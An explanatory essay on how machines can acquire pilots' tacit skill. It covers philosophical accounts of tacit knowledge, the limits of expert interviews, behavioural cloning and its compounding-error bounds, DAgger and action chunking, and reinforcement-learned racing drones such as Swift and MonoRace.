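# How autonomous systems acquire tacit skill: individual learning, fleet-wide learning and certification

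## What is tacit skill, and why is it hard to program?

Tacit skill is competence that its holder can demonstrate but cannot fully put into words or rules. Pilots and crane drivers have it, and so does anyone who can ride a bicycle. It is hard to program because engineers ordinarily make a machine do a job by writing the job out as steps, which they can't do for a skill that nobody can fully describe. They can instead let the machine learn from examples and practice, but then whoever must approve the machine has no list of steps to check it against.

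The *Airplane Flying Handbook*, published by the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), includes two rules for landing a light aeroplane in a gusting crosswind. In turbulent air, pilots often add half the gust factor (the amount by which gusts exceed the steady wind) to their approach speed, so a normal 70 knots becomes about 77 when the gust factor is 15. If full opposite rudder does not stop the aeroplane turning, the wind is too strong for that runway and the pilot has to land somewhere else. A programmer could code both rules in a few minutes.

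When landing in a crosswind, the pilot uses the rudder to point the nose down the runway, sees which way the aeroplane is drifting, and lowers the upwind wing. The FAA tells pilots to use "just enough bank to cancel the drift". As the aeroplane slows, its controls become less effective, so the pilot has to move them further and further, and correct promptly for gusts. These instructions describe the result the pilot should get, but the student has to learn the size and timing of the movements by making them.

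Cancelling drift can be automated with a standard feedback loop that measures the drift and moves the ailerons in proportion, many times a second. Airliners have landed automatically on this principle since the 1960s, within published wind limits. The engineers who built those systems worked out the control law from physics rather than by asking pilots, and they fitted instruments, such as radio altimeters, that do a different job from the pilot's eye. Where the instruments or the physical model are missing, the obvious source is the pilot's own skill, but pilots are poor at describing it.

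The landing flare shows how poorly words convey a tacit skill. In the flare, the pilot raises the nose just before touchdown to slow the descent. Benbassat and Abramson (2000), in *General Aviation Landing Flare Instructions*, reviewed flight manuals and research on how pilots judge when to begin. Pilots of light aircraft start the flare 10 to 20 feet above the ground, but their altimeters can be wrong by as much as 75 feet, so they judge the height mostly by eye. Different pilots use different visual cues, and most cannot explain how they do it. Instructors tell students to flare at the height of a double-decker bus, a hangar or half the wingspan. Pilots also get little practice, since a flare lasts about six seconds and a pilot with 5,000 flight hours has spent only about eight hours flaring. Entzinger (2009) likewise observed that even highly skilled pilots cannot explain their technique.

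Researchers who measure pilots from outside have not settled how pilots time the flare either. Pilots might flare at a fixed height or at a fixed time to contact, which is height divided by sink rate. A pilot who flared two seconds from contact would do so at 16 feet when sinking at 8 feet per second, and at 24 feet when sinking at 12. Entzinger tested four veteran airline pilots and one junior in a simulator, varying the wind and the aircraft's weight so that the sink rate changed while the view along the approach path stayed the same. The results contradicted the fixed-height rule. They fitted a third idea, that pilots watch the apparent motion of the runway's edges, at least as well as they fitted time to contact, but five pilots are too few to decide between the two. The ATSB's *Investigation of Visual Flight Cues*, a simulation study from Australia's transport safety bureau, gave some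 support to time to contact.

### Knowing how, and the stages of learning it

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the distinction between knowing that and knowing how its standard form in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Knowing that is knowledge of facts, such as the fact that a wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, while knowing how is an ability, such as being able to land. Ryle argued against the view that people act intelligently by first consulting a rule and then applying it. A person can consult a rule well or badly, since they have to pick the right rule and notice that it applies. If doing that well required consulting a second rule, the second would require a third, and so on, and nobody would ever act. So some abilities must work without consulting a rule first.

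Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. On their view, a person who can ride a bicycle knows of a particular way of riding that it is a way for them to ride. Even if they are right, an engineer gains little, because the cyclist can still identify that way only by riding.

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, put his own version in a phrase: "we can know more than we can tell". He too used the bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to the right steers to the right, and the curve brings the bicycle back up. For a lean of angle θ at speed v, the balancing turn has radius R, where

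1/R = g tan θ / v²

and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Half the speed calls for a curve four times as tight. Cyclists roughly obey this formula, hardly any of them know it, and learning it does not keep a beginner upright. A true rule can exist, then, and play no part in the skill of the person whose behaviour fits it.

In *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980), Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus, an operations researcher and a philosopher at Berkeley, described how a learner gets from rules to this kind of skill. The paper, funded by the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, draws its examples from flying, chess and foreign languages. A novice pilot applies rules to things anyone can recognise without experience, such as an instrument reading or the tilt of the horizon. A competent pilot also recognises recurring patterns, such as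 being close to a stall, which an instructor can teach only by pointing out good examples. A proficient pilot also has a sense of what matters. On the way to a safe landing, the pilot attends to the aeroplane's angle to the runway and ignores the terrain beyond it unless a missed approach becomes likely. The proficient pilot still works out what to do from remembered maxims, whereas for an expert the situation itself prompts the response. Mastery, the last stage, is expertise in moments of complete absorption. (Later versions add an "advanced beginner" after the novice and stop at the expert.) Pilots told the Dreyfuses that as experts they no longer felt they were flying an aeroplane, only that they were flying, and that they flew worse if they suddenly reflected on what they were doing.

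The evidence for the flying stages consisted of pilot interviews and instruction manuals. These are reasonable evidence of how flying feels at different levels, but much weaker evidence that experts have stopped using rules, since a person might follow rules without being aware of them. The Dreyfuses granted that no argument in principle excludes this and said only that no experiment supported it. They did cite an experiment on reasoning in which 22 of 24 people solved a logical problem about stamps on envelopes, while only 7 solved the same problem with arbitrary symbols. It shows that familiar material helps people reason, but not that experts have no rules. Whether experts follow unconscious rules makes little difference to a programmer, because whatever they have gained since the novice stage came from cases, and they cannot state it as a list.

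### Which kinds could a machine acquire?

The sociologist Collins argued in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) that Polanyi's term covers three different things. Relational tacit knowledge is what someone could tell but does not, because it is secret or because the expert does not realise the learner needs it. For example, a captain may know that the wind curls round a particular hangar and never mention it. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as the ability to balance, which people have but cannot explain. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals share it by taking part in that society.

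On this account a machine could acquire relational and somatic knowledge. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, Collins wrote that people can in principle make both kinds explicit, however hard that is in practice. The bicycle formula, for example, is useless to a cyclist, but a fast enough controller could use it. Collins thought nobody could make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", meaning that no series of small steps from present understanding leads there. His example was a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal depends on what people accept. Pilots make many judgements of this kind, including what an air traffic controller means by a hurried request, or how rough a ride passengers should put up with to save ten minutes.

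Charles Lowney, one of the reviewers, questioned Collins's account of bodily skill. A martial artist may answer a strike never encountered before in a way that is both new and right, which looks like more than a fixed bodily routine. Collins replied that what counts as right here is social, because hitting the opponent over the head with a baseball bat would win the fight but would not be a right move. He also said that real skills nearly always mix the three kinds of tacit knowledge. His reply addresses what makes a movement right, but leaves open how a body produces one that fits a situation it has never been in. For a machine in a gust, this is most of the problem.

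Machine learning suggests another answer to Collins. Networks trained on large collections of text and video pick up a good deal of social convention that nobody spelled out for them. A defender of Collins could say that such a network depends on the behaviour of people who do belong to the society, and will become outdated when their conventions change. I doubt that either side can win this argument in general terms, and a narrower point is more useful for aviation. Collins counted building a machine as a way of making knowledge explicit, reasoning that nobody would build a machine they could not use and interpret. Trained networks challenge that idea, because their makers can use them without being able to read any rule from their millions of parameters. A pilot's skill can therefore pass to a machine even though neither the pilot nor the machine's makers can explain it.

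### Why interviewing experts did not work

In the 1970s and 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers tried to program skill directly by building expert systems, programs that reason with hundreds of if-then rules taken from specialists. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote the answers down as rules, and ran the program on sample cases. The engineer then showed the specialist where the program went wrong and repeated the process. Some of these systems worked. MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections, did well in comparisons with physicians. But the interviews were slow and produced too few usable rules. Edward Feigenbaum, who led much of the work at Stanford, called knowledge acquisition the field's bottleneck.

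More patient questioning can bring out relational knowledge, but it is less effective when people asked for their rules give the ones they learned in training, as they tend to do. Dreyfus and Dreyfus cited research on judges setting bail and passing sentence. The judges followed the published guidelines in laboratory settings, but in court the same judges relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers. A knowledge engineer who had interviewed them would probably have programmed the guidelines.

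Something similar happened with pilots. Air Force instructors in the 1970s taught students to scan their instruments in a wagon-wheel pattern, returning to the attitude indicator in the middle after checking each of the others, although they told students to adapt the pattern for themselves. In *Visual Scanning*, De Maio, Parkinson and Thorpe showed slides of a cockpit panel to twelve students and twelve instructors and timed how quickly they noticed a wrong reading. Anyone who checks the instruments in a fixed order will be slower to spot errors on the later ones, so the order of reaction times should be the same for small and large errors. Four students showed such a consistent order, but no instructor did. The instructors were nevertheless more accurate and faster, averaging about 1.8 seconds against the students' 2.0.

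De Maio and colleagues had expected the opposite and concluded that experienced pilots adapt their scan to the task. The result is only suggestive, because the slides were still pictures and instructors who rechecked instruments out of habit would have looked inconsistent. The statistical evidence is also weak. The difference between four and none was significant in the published test, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.09. Even so, anyone who had coded the wagon wheel as the expert's method would have had no evidence that experts use it.

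### What pilots add to the procedures

Airline flying has more written procedure than almost any other job, but it still leaves some decisions to pilots' judgement. *How Operators Can Create Safety in an Uncertain World* (Burnell, Laursen and Waites, 2022) gives examples from daily work. Auto-thrust, the system that adjusts engine power to hold an airliner's speed, can unsettle the flight path in very gusty air, so pilots may switch it off. They may also depart from the flight computer's descent profile, staying high above turbulent cloud and then descending faster than normal, or keeping up speed to melt ice off the wings before landing. They can also anticipate a gust front from the look of a storm or from another crew's warning.

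The three worked for associations of pilots and air traffic controllers, and they offered examples without counting how often such things happen or go wrong. Shorrock (2024) interviewed Burnell, an airline captain, who said of pilots' practical know-how, "As soon as you write it down, you've almost corrupted it". He reasoned that writing down a practice separates it from the situations that gave it a purpose. He also thought that first officers at small bases, where crews know one another, had more ways of handling the aircraft than those at large bases, where people keep to standard procedure. This evidence again comes from the same witness, so it adds detail but no independent support.

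*Brains scanned on final*, an article from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), describes a brain-imaging experiment in which pilots had to decide whether to land in poor visibility. The more experienced pilots decided correctly 80 per cent of the time, against 62 per cent for a moderately experienced group, so even they were wrong one time in five. The Flight Safety Foundation described a study in which pilots believed they had kept a high level of instrument-flying skill, but every manoeuvre they flew fell below the standard for a US airline transport licence. Experience therefore does improve performance, but pilots can lose skill without noticing. The larger claim that pilots routinely fill gaps in the procedures rests mostly on what pilots say. A machine that copied pilots would copy their lapses too, though it would probably gain something valuable that the procedures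 alone don't provide.

### The vocabulary of learning machines

Training a machine instead of programming it produces a policy, a learned function that turns what the machine senses into what it does next. For a landing aeroplane, the inputs might be airspeed, height, drift and a camera image, and the outputs might be positions for the rudder, ailerons, elevator and throttle. The policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's numerical parameters.

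Imitation learning trains a machine on records of what a skilled person did in each situation, so the person doesn't have to explain the skill. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, adjusts the policy's parameters until its output matches the person's action as closely as possible. Researchers have tried this with pilots in flight simulators. Reinforcement learning doesn't need a demonstrator. The machine tries actions, a score measures the outcome, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. But an engineer still has to write the score, and a score for landing well has to put into numbers some of what pilots know tacitly about good landings.

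Both methods suffer from distribution shift, a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it is used in. For example, a policy trained on calm days might be flown in gusts. One response is to start with much broader training data, as vision-language-action models do. These are large networks, pretrained on general collections of images and text, that take camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and output robot movements. Another response is to use a fleet, meaning many machines of the same kind whose operator can collect data from all of them and send new software back.

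Three questions about such machines are easy to confuse. The first, acquisition, is how a machine gains the skill, and how much of it can be learned from demonstration or practice, and how much only from that machine's own time in service. The second, sharing, is what happens when one machine's experience changes the others. Human pilots pass on know-how slowly, in conversation, and each ends up with a personal version of it, whereas an operator can copy a policy to a whole fleet overnight, including its faults. The third, certification, is what would justify letting the machine carry passengers. Regulators license human pilots on tests and logged hours, without requiring them to explain how they flare, but have traditionally asked the makers of aircraft software for written requirements and evidence that the software meets each one.

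## Can a machine learn a pilot's skill by imitating the pilot?

A machine can learn to repeat a flight that a pilot has demonstrated, as researchers showed in a simulator in 1992. It becomes much less reliable when something pushes it off the demonstrated path, and much of the later work on imitation addresses this problem.

### The Learning to Fly experiment

In *Learning to Fly* (1992), Sammut, Hurst, Kedzier and Michie recorded three people flying a simulated Cessna and used the recordings to build an autopilot. Michie later named the method behavioural cloning. Bain and Sammut described the experiment in detail in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (2001).

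Each person flew the same flight plan 30 times. They took off and climbed to 2,000 feet, flew level, turned right, turned left back towards the runway, lined up with it, descended and landed. They used a mouse as the control stick and the keyboard for thrust and flaps. Nobody used the rudder, so the experiment left out the crosswind technique described earlier.

Whenever a pilot changed a control setting, the simulator logged the new setting along with the aeroplane's attitude, rates of rotation, speed, height and position. A flight produced up to 1,000 of these records, and the whole experiment about 90,000. Since an action is a response to something the pilot saw earlier, the researchers paired each one with the state of the aeroplane a short time before. They could only estimate the delay, because people take at least a second to react to a surprise but pilots may prepare a movement before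 an expected event.

The researchers gave the records to C4.5, a program that builds decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of tests on the data, and each branch ends in an action. C4.5's trees can only output named actions, so the researchers first sorted the control settings into ranges, such as a gentle or a strong pull on the stick. They split the flight into seven stages, and for each stage they built one tree each for the elevator, ailerons, thrust and flaps, for a total of 28 trees per pilot.

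One pilot's decision tree for the elevator during take-off had only two tests. If the nose was more than 4 degrees above the horizon, or the aeroplane was standing still, the stick stayed level. Otherwise the autopilot pulled it back strongly. Because the autopilot reproduced the pilot's reaction delay, the nose kept rising to about 11 degrees, close to what the pilot usually reached. Trees for different controls could work together even though they were not linked. In the left turn, the aileron tree banked the aeroplane and the elevator tree pulled back harder as the bank grew, which produced a coordinated turn.

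The autopilot flew the whole plan smoothly, including the landing. Bain and Sammut showed the profile of one complete flight but gave no count of successes and failures. The autopilot had learned how to perform each manoeuvre, but code that the researchers wrote by hand decided when one stage ended and the next began.

The researchers trained each autopilot on a single pilot's logs because people flew the same plan in different ways. To hold a steady height, one pilot might adjust the throttle, the preferred technique, while another might keep correcting with the elevator. An autopilot trained on both pilots could have flown worse than one trained on either, because C4.5 built the throttle and elevator trees separately. If the plane began to sink, the autopilot might have made both corrections at once, or neither.

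### The clean-up effect

Some clones performed more steadily than the people they copied, which researchers call the clean-up effect. A pilot's log contains lapses of attention and the corrections that follow. A decision tree grows extra branches to fit these oddities, and pruning removes branches that too few examples support. The 1992 team pruned more and more heavily until the autopilot could no longer control the aeroplane, then kept the smallest trees that still worked.

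Averaging has the same effect in a policy that outputs numbers. If a pilot's stick movements in one situation vary randomly around the right value with standard deviation s, the average of n movements has a standard deviation of s/√n, so averaging 25 examples cuts the random error to a fifth. Averaging doesn't remove consistent errors, so a clone of a pilot who always flares late will also flare late.

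In *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, Bratko (1997) reported that researchers had occasionally seen the effect in every task they had tried, including balancing a pole, flying simulated Cessnas and F-16s, and operating cranes. The crane operators had as much trouble explaining their skill as pilots do. In a study by Urbančič and Bratko, one operator's instructions were to change the force "a little before the next minimum" of an oscillation. Attempts to turn such instructions into a control program never worked, but clones made from operators' logs did.

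The clones succeeded mostly in conditions close to those of the demonstrations. Sammut had helped build the first flying clones, but he and Bain acknowledged that a clone could fail entirely in a situation outside its training data. They also cited Michie's own description of such behaviour as "mindless". Bratko added that a given set of logs might not produce a working clone.

### Teaching the clone what the pilot is aiming for

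The early clones mapped situations directly to actions, without representing a goal. A rule such as "bank left until the heading reaches 114 degrees" contains no reference to the runway the turn is meant to reach, so it stays the same even if a gust has blown the aeroplane to one side.

One remedy was to return partly to interviewing experts. In 1995 Stirling asked them to rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly each control affected each quantity they cared about, and generated a controller from the answers. It flew the same flight plan more smoothly and robustly than the clones. But someone had to specify the goals much more exactly, so that "turn left" became a bank of 25 degrees, plus or minus 2, with further limits on pitch, airspeed and climb.

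Bain and Sammut tried to learn the goals from the logs instead. Their method, GRAIL, learned one set of rules for what the pilot seemed to be aiming for, such as a nose angle at a given height and distance from the runway, and a second set for the control movements that would achieve it. For the take-off and climb, this cut the program from 221 lines to 65 and the number of recorded flights used from 30 to one. For the landing, it cut the program from 8,542 lines to 680, using five flights. But GRAIL flew a reasonable approach and had not yet landed, so some of the missing lines may have been necessary.

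The system in *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly* (Isaac and Sammut, 2003) also learned goals and control separately. It flew manoeuvres in turbulence, and Isaac and Sammut could reuse what it had learned on a route that included new manoeuvres. They got better results by allowing for pilots' reaction times and anticipation, which the 1992 team had handled with a fixed delay.

Šuc, Bratko and Sammut (2004), in *Learning to Fly Simple and Robust*, used what they called indirect controllers. An indirect controller works out where the pilot would want the aeroplane to be a moment later. It then uses a learned model of the aeroplane to predict what each possible action A would do, and picks the one that comes closest:

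action = the A that minimises the difference between model(state, A) and the desired trajectory

Pilots flew a simulated PC-9, a turboprop training aircraft, around a circuit marked by eight square "windows", each 200 feet across. A learning program used their logs to derive rules that contained no numbers. For example, the further left the next window was, the more the aeroplane should bank left. The researchers then filled in the numbers at random, within limits set by the rules and by some common-sense knowledge of flying. Of the 50 resulting controllers, 27 completed the circuit and landed, passing through at least five windows and missing any others by less than 100 feet.

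The researchers next added turbulence, which the demonstrations had not included, and tested ten controllers that had flown the circuit perfectly. All ten still met the same standard. Eight of the ten also met it on a changed route, with a sharper left turn and a climbing right turn that no pilot had demonstrated. This is good evidence that a clone can cope with some new conditions if it represents a goal. It is weaker evidence of how much the goal helps, because the researchers compared their clones with earlier ones on similar tasks and did not run both on the same test. The airspeed rule still depended on the layout of the original circuit.

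One of the simplest controllers that fitted the rules set the bank angle to 1.8 times the angle to the next window. If the window was 10 degrees to the left, the controller banked 18 degrees left. This is proportional feedback, which engineers also use to make an autopilot cancel drift.

### Does a readable tree explain the skill?

Michie and Camacho (1994), in *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, described clones as "symbolic representations of subcognitive behaviours". If they were right, cloning would make tacit skill explicit, and a student could read in the decision tree what the pilot could not explain. An 8,542-line landing program is too long to be useful to a reader, but some trees are short enough.

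Bratko tested the idea on a simpler skill. Eight students learned to control a simulated cart with a pole balanced on it, pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. They saw only four moving bars and did not know what they were controlling. Two students who had succeeded at least once then tried to write their method down as a program. After about a week they had written several versions of about 30 lines each, none of which completed the task, although a one-line formula from control theory can.

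One of the two students, Andrej Zalar, later ran a learning program on records of his own performance and obtained several controllers that worked. Bratko found that one of them, a readable tree, reversed the direction of the push about five times as often as Zalar did. Its movements looked more like those of the textbook formula than like Zalar's, so the tree described a different way of doing the task.

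Bratko then replaced the exact measurements with rough descriptions, such as "leaning left", and included the direction of the previous push. The new tree's rule was to keep pushing one way until the pole was nearly upright, and a controller built from it moved much as Zalar had. But Bratko had chosen the exact switching points by comparing the controller's movements with Zalar's, so the resemblance came partly from his choices.

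A readable tree therefore makes explicit one way of doing the task, which may not be the expert's way, as with the bicycle formula. To claim that it is the expert's way, one would have to show that the tree predicts what the expert does in situations outside the log. This matters less to an engineer checking the machine, because the tree contains the machine's whole rule even if the pilot uses another. Neural networks can take camera images as input, which these decision trees could not, but an engineer can't read their rules in the same way.

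### How small errors add up

Suppose the policy chooses a wrong action at a fraction e of the steps when engineers test it on the pilot's own flights. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, it would make about e × T mistakes in a flight of T steps. But if the policy banks slightly too much, the aeroplane goes somewhere the pilot never went. The log has no examples from there, so the next action is more likely to be wrong too.

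In the worst case, the policy never recovers from its first mistake. A first mistake at step 1 spoils all T steps, one at step 2 spoils T − 1, and so on. Each of these has a probability of at most e, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most

e × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = e × T(T + 1)/2

Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) gives a slightly looser bound of this kind, e × T². Doubling the length of a flight doubles the number of mistakes the policy makes but quadruples the possible damage.

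If e = 0.001 and T = 1,000, about the number of control actions in one of the 1992 flights, mistakes that didn't affect later steps would spoil one step per flight on average. The sum above gives about 500 spoiled steps, and the looser bound gives 1,000, the entire flight. A policy that made independent mistakes at exactly this rate and never recovered would fly 37 per cent of its flights without a mistake, and would average about 368 spoiled steps across all flights.

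### Correcting the machine's own mistakes

An obvious remedy is to collect examples from the situations where the machine goes wrong. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced a procedure for this called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Engineers train a first policy on the pilot's flights and let it fly. The pilot then gives the right action for each state the policy reached. The engineers add these examples to the earlier ones, retrain the policy and repeat.

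The error rate e now measures mistakes in situations that the machine gets into. The bound falls to about e × T × u, where u is the largest number of steps that one wrong action can spoil if the pilot takes over immediately afterwards. If a wrong action spoils one step, the example above gives one spoiled step instead of 1,000, and if recovery takes ten steps, it gives ten. Keeping e at 0.001 is harder, though, because the policy must match the pilot in unusual attitudes as well as on a normal approach. Ross and colleagues tested the procedure on a kart-racing video game. The kart kept falling off the track under a policy trained only on demonstrations, even with more data, but stopped doing so after 15 rounds of DAgger.

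Pilots would find the labelling awkward, because they would have to watch a recording of the machine's flight and state how far they would have moved the stick at each moment. People with tacit skill do this badly. Kelly and colleagues (2019) proposed *HG-DAgger* (HG for "human-gated"), a version for human experts. The expert watches the machine drive or fly, takes over when it gets into trouble, steers it to safety and returns control. Only the expert's actions go into the new training data. Kelly and colleagues tested the method on driving, in simulation and with a real car.

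Years earlier, Shiraz and Sammut's *Acquiring Control Knowledge from Examples Using Ripple-down Rules and Machine learning* had described a similar approach to flight. The pilot could pause the autopilot when it went wrong and see which rules had produced the error. The pilot then compared the new case with the one that had led to the faulty rule, and used the difference to write an exception. When a manoeuvre was too fast to reason about, the pilot switched to manual control and flew it correctly, and a learning program used the record of that flying to extend the rules.

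With any of these methods, the expert has to be present and let the machine get into some trouble before stepping in. This carries little risk in a simulator, but in a real landing flare an instructor has only seconds to recognise and correct a mistake.

### What the bounds leave out

The e × T² figure is an upper bound, and a real policy may do far better. Many aeroplanes tend to return to steady flight after a small disturbance, so the effect of a wrong action often fades. But the bound depends on e, and an error rate measured in calm air may not hold in gusts. The bound also assigns the same maximum penalty to every step, although a mistake six feet above the runway matters more than one in the cruise. It counts errors as departures from the teacher's actions, so a perfect copy of a bad pilot would have no errors.

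Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that damage need not grow with the square of the flight's length. The classical argument holds e fixed as flights get longer, but a longer flight also provides more training examples. They therefore put an upper limit on the probability that the clone departs from the expert at least once during a flight. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, this limit falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrated flights, whatever their length. If the probability is 1 per cent, the clone loses at most 1 per cent of the total score at stake. The result assumes that one policy serves the whole flight and that longer flights do not need a more complicated policy. They also proved that, under similar conditions, DAgger-style questioning of the expert cannot improve on the worst case without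 further assumptions.

This is encouraging for choices such as "flaps up or down", where a clone can match the expert exactly. But a stick position is continuous, so a learned policy will nearly always get it slightly wrong. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the machine is stable and the expert acts smoothly. This happens because the expert stays close to a good path, so the records contain little about how to respond a short distance away from it. A clone can match the expert closely on the path and still respond wrongly beside it, making a small deviation larger. A deviation that grows by 1 per cent at each step is about 21,000 times larger after 1,000 steps, while one that shrinks by 1 per cent at each step almost disappears.

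The proof covers clones that choose a single smooth action from the current state, and it describes the worst case, not the usual one. The exponential growth need not occur if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the good path. Bain and Sammut had similarly observed that training with noise made a clone somewhat more robust. A clone can also avoid this growth by choosing its actions in a more complicated way, such as planning several at once.

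### Predicting a sequence of actions

Many current vision-language-action models predict a short sequence of movements instead of one at a time, a technique called action chunking. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao et al., 2023) popularised it. The paper's two-armed robot learned tasks such as slotting a battery into place from about ten minutes of demonstrations per task, and succeeded 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Physical Intelligence's π0 model predicts 50 actions at a time, which is one second of movement for a robot that takes 50 commands a second.

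Zhang and colleagues (2025) explained why chunking helps in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning for Continuous Control*. While a chunk runs, the policy does not react to its own small deviations and so cannot amplify them, and a stable machine damps them out. For unstable machines, they recommended adding disturbances to the demonstrations. Their explanation is better than the common one, that chunking leaves fewer chances to go wrong. Splitting 1,000 steps into chunks of 50 leaves only 20 decisions, but this is not enough by itself. If a chunk of 50 is 50 times as likely to contain a mistake as a single step, e rises to 0.05, and e × T² comes to 20 spoiled chunks, which is again the whole task.

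Chunking also preserves some of the timing that Bratko's first clone lost. Zalar usually kept pushing in one direction for five to eight time steps, but the clone made a new decision at every step and kept changing direction. But a robot that commits to a full second of movement cannot respond to anything that happens during it, so many systems start a new prediction before the old chunk has finished. An aeroplane close to the ground in a gust would need short chunks.

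How well these models can learn from demonstrations alone depends a great deal on how varied the demonstrations are. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), Lin and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 robot trials. Adding new environments and objects improved performance much more than adding demonstrations with familiar ones. With enough variety, their policies succeeded about 90 per cent of the time on two tasks in new places. By this standard, 30 flights of one plan from one runway provided little variety. Physical Intelligence also reported in 2025 that its π0.5 model could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes not in its training data, though it sometimes failed.

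A 90 per cent success rate may be useful in a kitchen, where a robot arm that drops a cup can often try again, but it would be disastrous for landing an aircraft. The robots could also learn more than demonstrations had taught them. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence described π*0.6, a model that learned from human corrections and its own practice as well as from demonstrations. The company reported that the additional training more than doubled the rate at which robots completed some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved their failures.

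## What can a machine learn by practising that it cannot learn by imitation?

A machine that practises can find ways of flying that no teacher showed it, and can learn to recover from its own mistakes. Drones trained this way have beaten champion human pilots. But engineers struggle to write a training score that covers everything a skilled pilot cares about.

Through reinforcement learning, a machine can discover that a tighter turn would have been faster. A clone cannot discover this, although it can fly more steadily than its pilot, as the clean-up effect showed. Morales and Sammut later used the two methods together in *Learning to Fly by Combining Reinforcement Learning with Behavioural Cloning* (2004).

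### Reward, value and update

Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich and Intel, is a good example of the method. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, trained it to fly through a series of square gates. At every time step in the simulator, the policy received a reward:

reward = progress towards the next gate + keeping that gate in view + smooth commands − crash penalty

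Progress was how much closer the aircraft had come to the gate since the previous step, multiplied by a fixed weight. A crash carried a 5-point penalty and ended the attempt. The reward did not specify which line to fly.

If the policy simply took the largest immediate reward, it would head straight for each gate and might come out badly placed for the next. So the researchers also trained a second network, called a critic, to estimate the value of each situation, meaning the total reward the policy can expect from there on. Training then compares what happened after an action with what the critic expected:

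advantage = reward collected + value of the new situation − value of the old one

Suppose the critic predicts that the drone will collect 10 more points as it nears a gate. The drone swings wide, collects 1 point, and reaches a position the critic values at 10.5. The advantage is 1 + 10.5 − 10 = 1.5, so the update makes swinging wide more likely in that situation. A negative advantage would make it less likely. Swift's training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how much each update can change the policy, because advantages measured on the old policy's flights become unreliable once the behaviour has changed a lot. The critic is needed only during training, so the finished drone carries just the policy.

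Learning by practice takes a great many attempts. Swift's training ran 100 simulated drones in parallel for a total of 100 million steps. Each attempt lasted at most 1,500 steps, so there were at least about 67,000 attempts, many of which would have wrecked a real drone. In simulation, the training took 50 minutes on one workstation. In Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*, Guido de Croon, who worked on a later racing drone, also explained that a simulator was used because the method needs "like millions of tries".

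### From the simulator to the real aircraft

A simulated drone never behaves exactly like a real one, because air flows around the propellers in ways that are hard to model and the camera image blurs at high speed. To test how much this matters, Kaufmann and colleagues trained a policy in an idealised simulator. It completed the course there but could not finish a single lap once they added realistic aerodynamics or sensor errors, which is another example of distribution shift.

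Engineers can reduce the gap by fitting the simulator to real flights. The Swift team flew three runs on the real course, about 50 seconds in total, while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's true position. They compared these recordings with the drone's own position estimates and with the accelerations the simulator predicted. They then added models of both kinds of error to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps. Repeating the procedure brought almost no further improvement.

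The other standard remedy is domain randomisation, which changes the simulator's physical constants between attempts. The policy therefore trains on a range of slightly different drones, and the engineers hope that the real one falls within that range. Kaufmann and colleagues included a randomised policy in their comparison, and it too failed to finish a lap under realistic conditions. But they tested only one version of the method, and a team from Delft University of Technology later won a race using another version.

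*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the Delft drone. The team varied nearly all the constants, including thrust, drag and motor delay, by 40 or 50 per cent for most of the networks they trained. The policy was small, with three layers of 64 neurons, and sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. On the fastest lap, some measured forces and motor speeds differed from the basic model by more than 30 per cent, yet the drone stayed under control.

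The team also flew each network 100 times in simulation. The average simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but the simulated crash rates were less accurate because the simulator did not properly model errors in the drone's camera-based estimate of its position. The crash rate is the figure that matters most for a passenger aircraft. All the networks succeeded in roughly 90 per cent of simulated flights, but M17, which won the time trial, completed only five of seven real ones. In both crashes, high forces had overloaded the accelerometer. The engineers then programmed the drone to replace overloaded readings with predicted ones, and M17 completed its remaining three flights, which are too few to establish a new success rate.

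### Racing against champions

Swift raced three champion pilots, who had a week to practise on the course. Each race was three laps of 75 metres. Swift won 15 of the 25 races, including most of those against each pilot, and its best time was half a second faster than the pilots' best.

The autonomous drone Swift gained much of its time over human pilots in tight turns. In the split-S, a descending half-loop through two gates, the pilots were faster at the beginning and end but slower overall. Kaufmann and colleagues suggested that pilots plan only about one gate ahead, whereas Swift's training used a value estimate that includes rewards much further ahead. The result is good evidence that practice can find a better line than experts use, but the explanation is still a hypothesis. Swift also had physical advantages. It responded in 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert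 pilots, and it had motion sensors, while the pilots, standing on the ground, could not feel the drone accelerate. The pilots had a faster camera, and they could cope with changes in lighting and carry on after a crash, which Swift could not.

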